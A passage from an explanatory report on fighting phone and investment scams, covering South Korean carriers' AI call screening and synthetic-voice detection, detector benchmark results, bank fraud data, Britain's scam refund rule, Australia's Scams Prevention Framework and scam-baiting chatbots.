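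A synthetic voice does not prove fraud, because businesses use synthetic voices for routine calls and ixi-O itself can have an AI answer unknown numbers for the customer. Detecting one is most useful as a further reason for suspicion when the conversation also sounds like a scam.

### The companies' own figures

LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy for its scam detection. KT reported 91.6% for the first half of 2025, when its service analysed about 14.6 million calls, and set a target of 95%, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). The companies measured these figures themselves, and the reports don't specify what they are percentages of. That matters because most calls are legitimate. If one call in a hundred were a scam, an app that never warned anyone would be 99% accurate. Customers need to know what share of scams the app catches and how often it wrongly warns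 them about a legitimate call.

The estimates of prevented losses are less credible. LG Uplus says that Anti-DeepVoice detected over 5,500 manipulated voices within a month of its launch and prevented 290 billion won in losses. That is about 53 million won per call, almost exactly what the average victim lost at the time. The company seems to have assumed that every flagged call was a scam that would have succeeded. The estimate is also more than two and a half times what voice-phishing victims nationwide lost in an average month of early 2025.

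SK Telecom warned customers about 190,000 suspected scam calls in one month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing 26 Cases of Voice Phishing*. Police recorded about 2,100 voice-phishing cases a month in early 2025. Most scam calls fail, so this gap doesn't prove that the warnings were wrong, but it does mean that the number of warnings is a poor measure of money saved.

Banks' figures are more informative because they include what happened after the alarm. *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports data on the country's five major banks that the financial regulator gave to parliament.

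| Five major banks | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged as possible voice phishing | 796,000 | 1.11 million |
| Transactions the banks acted on | 125,000 | 157,000 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 4,343 | 8,760 |

In 2025 the banks confirmed fraud in about one in 18 of the transactions they acted on, up from one in 29 in 2024. This is an improvement, although some of the unconfirmed cases may also have been fraud. The phone companies could publish the same figures.

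### Why laboratory results do not carry over to phone calls

Researchers usually measure synthetic-voice detectors by their equal error rate. A detector scores each recording, and its operator sets the cut-off above which a recording counts as fake. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more real voices. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of real voices flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Random guessing has an equal error rate of 50%.

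*Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) reports that one detector had an error rate of 0.82% on a standard laboratory set. Another strong detector's error rate rose to 13.06% on Chinese recordings. Against some newer voice generators, the lowest error rate was 24.29%, and against others many detectors exceeded 60%. An error rate above 50% means that the detector tended to rate fake voices as more genuine than real ones.

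*VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on recent voice generators and ordinary audio processing. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%. At that setting, a customer would get about 29 false warnings per 100 genuine calls. A phone company would choose a cut-off that gave far fewer false warnings, but the app would then miss many more synthetic voices.

Phone compression causes part of the problem. Networks discard much of the sound to save bandwidth, and a traditional phone line carries almost nothing above about 3,400 hertz. If the abnormal frequencies are above that limit, they are lost before the call reaches the customer. LG Uplus trained its detector on 3,000 hours of calls, so the detector may have learned to use clues that survive compression, but it can't recover the lost sound.

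*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested a detector trained on clean recordings under seven transmission conditions, including phone lines. When the detector used all its acoustic features, its equal error rate varied by 13 percentage points between conditions. When it used only four features, based on the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, the rate varied by 3.4 points. The four features were less accurate overall, so the researchers recommend them for explaining a result to an investigator, not as a detector on their own.

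Compression can also lead detectors to mistake real voices for fake ones. Some new compression programs, called neural codecs, rebuild speech with a neural network, and some voice generators use the same technique. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that detectors may flag a genuine voice message if they treat traces of such a codec as a sign of fakery.

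Unfamiliar generators are probably a bigger problem than compression. The laboratory set on which one detector reached 0.82% includes phone-like transmission, so a good detector can handle compression when the kind of fake is familiar. A new generator leaves different traces, or fewer. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that no training collection can cover every combination of generator, language and phone line, and that real and synthetic speech will overlap more as generators improve.

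Some newer results are much better. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that more varied training data helped detectors recognise voices from nine commercial services. In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a large detector caught every sample from 16 of 17 recent voice generators and 28 of 30 from the other, while flagging 1.8% of the real recordings. It did worse on real speech that researchers had passed through neural codecs, missing a third of the recordings from one codec and flagging 4.9% of the unaltered recordings in that test. These results weaken the claim that detectors can't generalise, but a false alarm on one call in twenty would still make people switch the feature off.

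These studies tested research detectors, not the ones in the Korean apps. A fair test of the apps could follow the method in *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), in which 80 people role-played honest and fraudulent calls to a call centre, improvising around scripts and using voice generators of their choice. The researchers collected 2,263 call segments, 1,120 of them with fake voices, and did not train the detectors on any of the segments.

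### Sharing numbers and accounts

Since October 2025, banks, phone companies and investigators have shared information on suspicious numbers and accounts through the AI-based anti-phishing Sharing and Analysis Platform (ASAP). The Financial Services Commission estimates that the platform prevented 66.36 billion won in losses by July 2026 (*Vice Chairman presides over joint meeting on anti-voice phishing measures*, 2026). Victims lost 632.4 billion won over the same ten months, so if the estimate is right, the platform prevented roughly one won in losses for every 9.5 won lost.

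The phone companies have also made their own agreements with banks. KT agreed in May 2025 to send its scam detections to banks, which can watch the customer's account and block withdrawals. In a two-week test, SK Telecom's system helped IBK Industrial Bank stop 26 scams worth about 590 million won, an average of about 23 million won each. This result is better evidence than most of the companies' claims because it counts specific cases, although someone still had to judge that each was a scam.

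Stopping a scam before the victim transfers money matters because freezing accounts afterwards recovers a shrinking share of what was stolen. Banks froze 102,307 accounts used for fraud in 2025, up from 57,990 in 2021, but 최 reports that the share of stolen money returned to victims fell from 35.9% to 26.3%, because gangs often move the money elsewhere before the freeze.

In 2025 the government proposed making banks refund voice-phishing victims even when the bank was not at fault. That would give banks a reason to stop scams that their required procedures miss, but it could also mean higher charges or slower transfers for honest customers. The ruling party and the financial authorities discussed victim relief at the National Assembly that September, according to Financial News' *Damage in the First Half Alone Reaches 640 Billion* (2025). The duty does not seem to have taken effect by October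 2026. A review that month credited other measures, including suspensions of suspicious accounts, according to 이 (2026), *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*.

### Why losses fell

Voice-phishing cases in South Korea fell 46% in the first seven months of 2026, from 14,707 to 7,940, while the average loss fell about 14%. In Thailand, the average loss fell much more than the number of cases. The Korean pattern suggests that scammers are reaching or persuading fewer people, and that slowing payments has contributed less.

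Call screening is probably not the main reason voice phishing cases fell. ixi-O had been available since November 2024 and KT's service since January 2025, but losses roughly doubled in the first half of 2025. Cases began to fall only in October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026), two months before SK Telecom announced its service.

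Faster blocking of numbers by police and phone companies may better explain the fall in losses. A joint response centre opened on 29 September 2025 and brought together reports that people had previously made to three different hotlines. Since late November 2025, phone companies have also blocked numbers used in crimes within ten minutes. By August 2026, monthly losses were 25.7 billion won, down 76% from a year earlier (김, 2026, *1090억→257억…지독했던 보이스피싱 확 꺾였다*). SK Telecom blocked 250 million spam and scam calls in 2025, more than double the previous year's total (DigitalToday, 2026).

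Events abroad may also have reduced losses. Cambodia's crackdown was under way when losses first fell, and the sanctions on Prince Holding Group came in the same month. Nobody has separated the effect of blocked numbers from that of disrupted call centres. If the disruption mattered more, losses could rise again once the gangs settle elsewhere.

### Privacy

An app that analyses calls on the phone itself doesn't need to send the company a recording. Park and colleagues interviewed 30 people after testing the prototype on their phones. Most were willing to use or recommend such an app, but some said it felt like "being wiretapped" even after the researchers explained that everything stayed on the device. Thirteen were confident they were too young to fall for voice phishing, and several of them wanted the app only for others, such as their parents.

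Their unease has some basis, because a call app can do more than detect scams. In December 2025, after ixi-O had exposed some customers' call information, LG Uplus explained which functions used its servers. Scam detection and the synthetic-voice check ran on the phone, but the call-summary feature sent the text of the conversation to a server, which kept the summary for up to six months with the customer's consent, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*. Customers who had heard that ixi-O worked on the phone could easily have missed this exception.

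Sharing warnings with banks is also risky. The bank doesn't need to receive the conversation, but it learns that a customer may be talking to a scammer, and a false alarm could block a legitimate payment. Voiceprints need particular care because some callers in compounds are captives. Phone apps could still identify a trafficked man's voice as a criminal's after he returns home.

### Scams that never become phone calls

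These apps can do little against romance baiting, because most of the conversation is in encrypted chats. The occasional WhatsApp video call also bypasses the phone company's calling app. Android restricts other apps from recording calls, so Park and colleagues had to test their prototype with an audio clip. ixi-O can check links in messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main chat app, but romance baiters may not send a link for weeks.

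South Korean police count voice phishing separately from investment scams run in chat groups, known as "leading rooms", where supposed experts recommend what to buy. In the first seven months of 2025 they recorded 3,939 leading-room cases with losses of 343.8 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phishing Damages Near 800 Billion Won This Year, All-Time High* (2025). That is about 87 million won ($64,000) per case, well above the average for voice phishing. In early 2026, 94% of voice-phishing cases began with a call or text, but that figure covers only the kind of fraud that phone companies are best placed to stop.

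## Britain and Australia: who pays when the victim sent the money

Britain and Australia are too far away to cut off the compounds' electricity or raid them. When someone in either country decides to send money to a scammer, the victim's bank has the last chance to stop the payment. Since October 2024 Britain has made banks and other payment firms refund many of these victims. In 2025 Australia's parliament instead passed a law that makes companies cover the loss if they failed in a duty to prevent the scam.

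### How the Sawyers lost A$2.5 million

In 2023 Kim Sawyer, a former associate professor of finance in Melbourne, and his wife were looking for a safe investment for their retirement savings when they clicked on a Google advertisement for "St George Capital", which carried the logo of the Australian bank St George. A man with a British accent rang them, using the name of a real St George employee. Over the next weeks he wished them good weekends and mentioned that his own wife was pregnant. He offered them term deposits paying up to 6.5%, and later sold them over A$1 million of fake Commonwealth Bank bonds.

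The Sawyers made 26 transfers, many of them of A$100,000, according to *The $2.5 million scam that fooled both victims and banks*, an investigation by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE. The Australian Financial Review's *I lost $2.5m of my super to scammers* (2024) puts the number at 28. The money, about A$2.5 million (£1.3 million), went from accounts at AMP, Citibank and Macquarie Bank to accounts at four other Australian banks. The couple thought they were paying into term deposits in their own names.

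Macquarie was the first bank to warn them, three months after the transfers began. It refused to refund the A$850,000 it had sent. The receiving banks would not name the account holders, citing privacy. Sawyer told the Australian Financial Review that AMP had alerted Westpac, one of the receiving banks, but that Westpac released the money after the scammers lodged a complaint and threatened legal action.

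Gil tells the Sawyers' story in an article about Southeast Asian scam centres but does not link it to a particular centre. Sawyer said scammers "take your money and they take your soul", and that the authorities' lack of response felt like a second scam. Such refusals were normal in Australia, where victims bore 96% of scam losses, according to a 2023 report by the financial regulator, ASIC, cited by CHOICE.

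### Checking the payee's name

When the Sawyers made their transfers, their banks used only the account and branch numbers to direct the money. A payee-name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the payment is sent. With this check, the Sawyers would have typed their own names and seen a warning that the account belonged to someone else, which the caller would have struggled to explain.

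The check could also have helped Simon Elvins, who lost a A$275,000 home deposit. He believes a scammer hacked his conveyancer's email and sent him a false invoice. In both cases, the victim knew whose account the money was meant to reach.

A romance-baiting victim usually doesn't know whose name should be on the account. The scammer can give the mule's real name and call that person the trading platform's payment agent, and the bank's name check will then report a match. Scammers can also open accounts in a name that suits the story. CHOICE's *Will AFCA's new powers help scam victims get their money back?* says that a stolen driving licence is enough to open an Australian account in someone else's name.

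Sawyer, in *Australia lags on scam victim reimbursement*, writes that name checks cut fraud by 81% in the Netherlands and 35% in Britain, but gives no source for either figure. He also says the checks became compulsory in Britain in 2020. British consumers still lost £460 million to scams involving authorised payments in 2023. Losses might have been higher without the checks, but many scams evidently got past them. The Australian Banking Association says its members now offer name checks, which Sawyer considers five years too late.

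### Britain's refund rule

Britain's rule applies to transfers between British accounts by individuals, very small businesses and charities. The customer's bank has to refund a victim even if it did nothing wrong. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned from a consultancy, describes the main terms:

- The customer's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days.
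- The firm that received the money bears half of the refund.
- The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- It may refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for example by disregarding its warnings. It can't use this exception, or the excess, if the customer's vulnerability made it harder to resist the scam.
- Customers must report the scam within 13 months.

How the victim pays matters as much as the amount. The table compares three ways of sending £30,000, assuming the bank deducts the full excess and no firm pays more than it must.

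| What the victim does with the £30,000 | Victim's bank pays | Receiving firm pays | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it to a mule account in Britain | £14,950 | £14,950 | £100 |
| Sends it to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, then to the scammer | £0 | £0 | £30,000 |
| Sends it to an account abroad | £0 | £0 | £30,000 |

A victim who first transfers money to their own account at another British bank and then sends it to a mule can still qualify for a refund on the second transfer. But many romance-baiting victims buy cryptocurrency on a genuine exchange and send it to the fake platform, and the rule covers neither step.

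The 13-month limit is also a problem for people who believe in a fake investment for months. Frontier Economics cites 594 cases handled by Refundee, a company that represents victims. These cases suggest that investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to come to light. Refundee's clients may be slower to report than most, but if they are typical, many investment victims will miss the deadline.

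The regulator originally planned a refund limit of £415,000. It lowered the limit to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims, but not losses as large as the Sawyers'. National Seniors Australia converts the limit to A$161,000. Even if the Sawyers had lived in Britain and could have claimed the maximum from each of their three banks, the rule would have guaranteed them about A$483,000, less than a fifth of their loss.

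### How much victims get back

Between October 2024 and March 2026, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). There were 301,500 such claims, so the average refund was about £1,050. Most people who received refunds had therefore lost far less than a typical romance-baiting victim.

Frontier Economics puts the refund rate at 65%, up from 54% before the rule. This is lower than the 88% rate for people the rule covers because it counts nearly all confirmed scam losses, including many payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and customers' own accounts. The 65% is therefore the better guide to what victims as a whole can expect.

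A victim's chance of a refund also depends on the bank. Banks refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception. The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on clearer guidance about carelessness and transfers to customers' own accounts, and to decide in May 2027 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

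### Whether refunds make banks try harder

Supporters of refunds argue that banks will stop more scams if they have to pay for the ones they miss. Stephanie Tonkin of Australia's Consumer Action Law Centre told the Australian Financial Review in 2024 that compensation would "drive banks to improve and fortify their systems".

The British rule gave the strongest new incentive to firms that hold mule accounts. These firms had generally paid nothing when their customers received stolen money, but now they owe half of each refund. They can rarely get that money back from the scammer, since victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

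Frontier Economics found that scam losses through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, were about 21% (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The rule covered every firm at once, so there were no exempt firms to compare against. But the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%.

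Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because firms with very high fraud rates have easy improvements to make, and unusually bad periods tend to be followed by more normal ones. But the firms' own accounts make it more likely that the incentive helped. One firm that had not previously belonged to a voluntary refund scheme told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls. After a review led by its chief executive, it introduced new machine-learning models and began holding risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

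The evidence is much weaker for romance baiting. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many people who were still waiting for their profits. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded a rise in claims in 2025, but it counts each claim when the bank closes it, so many of the investment scams in its figures probably happened before the rule began. Neither set of figures can yet show whether investment scams are falling.

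Scammers may also be moving to payments that banks don't have to refund. The rule gives banks the least reason to stop these payments. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, an increase more than half the size of the £73 million fall. Estimated losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses don't cancel out the improvement, because they were already growing in 2023 and the £73 million figure accounts for many of them.

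Firms spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims under the rule. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in losses abroad, and if late-reported scams fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits exceed the costs because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible but impossible to measure.

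### Carelessness and false claims

Anna Bligh, then head of the Australian Banking Association, said in April 2024, before Britain's compulsory rule began, that the British approach to compensation had become a "real honeypot". Opponents fear that people who expect a refund will take less care (moral hazard) and that others will invent scams to claim money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) cited moral hazard in support of lowering the limit on refunds.

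After the rule began, the regulator reported no sign that customers had become much less careful, noting that firms had rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. That figure is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless.

In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, so most people could not have been relying on it. That may change as more people hear about refunds. If refunds make people careless, the effect would probably appear first in small online purchases, and the number of low-value scam payments did rise in the spring and summer of 2025. But Frontier Economics found some evidence that scammers were splitting their demands into smaller payments, which would also raise the number.

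Moral hazard is a poor explanation for romance baiting, because someone who expects a trading platform to double their savings is not thinking about a refund. However, a scammer could mention the reimbursement rule to reassure a doubtful target that the bank would cover any loss.

Firms rejected 0.2% of claims, worth 0.5% of the money claimed, because they concluded the customer had invented the scam. Some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove. Even if there were ten times as many as firms rejected on these grounds, they would make up about 5% of the money claimed. A large rise in false claims should also have raised reported losses, but those losses fell.

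### Australia's duties without a general refund

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, initially covers banks, phone companies and large digital platforms. They must take steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. A company that breaks them faces penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

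The framework leaves the details to industry codes. Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026), published with the drafts in May, outlines what they would require. Both sending and receiving banks would have to identify high-risk payments and act before the money is beyond recovery. Platforms would have to verify advertisers, including any financial licence they need, and check advertisements before publishing them. Such a check might have stopped the advertisement the Sawyers clicked on. Phone companies would have to look more closely at customers who send bulk texts or use Australian numbers from overseas.

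The Australian framework is broader than the British rule, which puts the cost on payment firms even when the scam began on a social network. But CHOICE says that dating apps, email services and online marketplaces fall outside the framework, although Australians lost A$139 million to romance scams in 2025. The draft rules would also exempt platforms that have fewer than 200,000 Australian users a month or belong to a group with global revenue of A$1 billion or less.

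Suppose an Australian victim sends about A$57,000, roughly equal to the £30,000 in the British example, to a mule account after the duties begin. The victim would first complain to the companies involved, and each would have to state whether it had met its duties. If they refused to pay, the victim could go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service. If AFCA found that the bank had ignored an obviously risky payment, it could order compensation. If every company had met its duties, the victim would bear the loss.

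Australia's approach is closer to Thailand's shared liability than to Britain's rule, and it covers far more than Singapore's framework for phishing losses. It could also help some victims whom Britain's rule leaves out, such as those who paid a cryptocurrency exchange. The draft duty to spot high-risk payments does not seem to depend on where the money is going, so these victims could at least argue that their bank should have intervened.

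But in Australia, someone has to investigate who was at fault. British firms decide 82% of claims within five business days, partly because they don't have to settle whose mistake it was. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) received 6,706 scam complaints in the year to June 2026, up 12%, before its new role had begun (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). Since March 2026, AFCA has been able to examine the banks that received the money. The Sawyers' savings passed through four such banks, so that power would have mattered to them.

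### The A$3,000 proposal

The Australian government has proposed automatic refunds only for verified losses under A$3,000. Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) says that most scam complaints involve less than that, though they account for a small fraction of the money lost. Refunding these losses without an investigation makes sense because investigating could cost more than the refund, and it would leave AFCA more time for large cases.

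Sawyer objects that people with the largest losses would have to fight for compensation, while those with the smallest would get it automatically. Consumer groups called the government's plans "weak and confusing" in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026). Information Age reports that the industries that would have to pay also criticised the proposal.

Daniel Mulino, the responsible minister, defended the low threshold by saying that a higher one might lead criminals "to see Australia as a soft target", according to SBS. Meta, which could have to contribute to refunds, argued that refunds would make users less vigilant. Measured losses in Britain fell with a limit more than 50 times as high, which gives these arguments little support. The British figures don't prove that a high limit would be safe in Australia, especially for investment scams, for which Britain's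 results are not yet known.

In August 2026 the law firm Mallesons expected the final codes and rules in the second half of the year. The companies' duty to share information about scams will come later, and the government is aiming for the end of 2027.

### Chatbots that keep scammers talking

Some of that information could come from chatbots that pose as victims. Apate.ai, an Australian company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, runs such bots and has worked with Commonwealth Bank. A bot that poses as an interested target until the scammer asks for money may obtain the number of a mule account or the address of a fake trading site. The bank that holds the account can then freeze it, and other banks can stop payments to it, perhaps before any real victim has complained.

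The time that bots waste probably matters less. Koorimannil, the captive in eastern Myanmar, chatted with more than 100 people at once, so a single bot would have taken up about 1% of his attention. Bots would have to make up a large share of a worker's chats before real targets noticed a difference. If the syndicate uses a language model to write the replies, a wasted conversation takes up even less of a worker's time.

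Hours of conversation are therefore a poor measure of success. A bank could instead count how many mule accounts the bots found before a victim reported them, and how much money it stopped from reaching those accounts. Scammers may respond by asking for a small deposit before they reveal anything useful, and a bot with no money to send would then collect little information.
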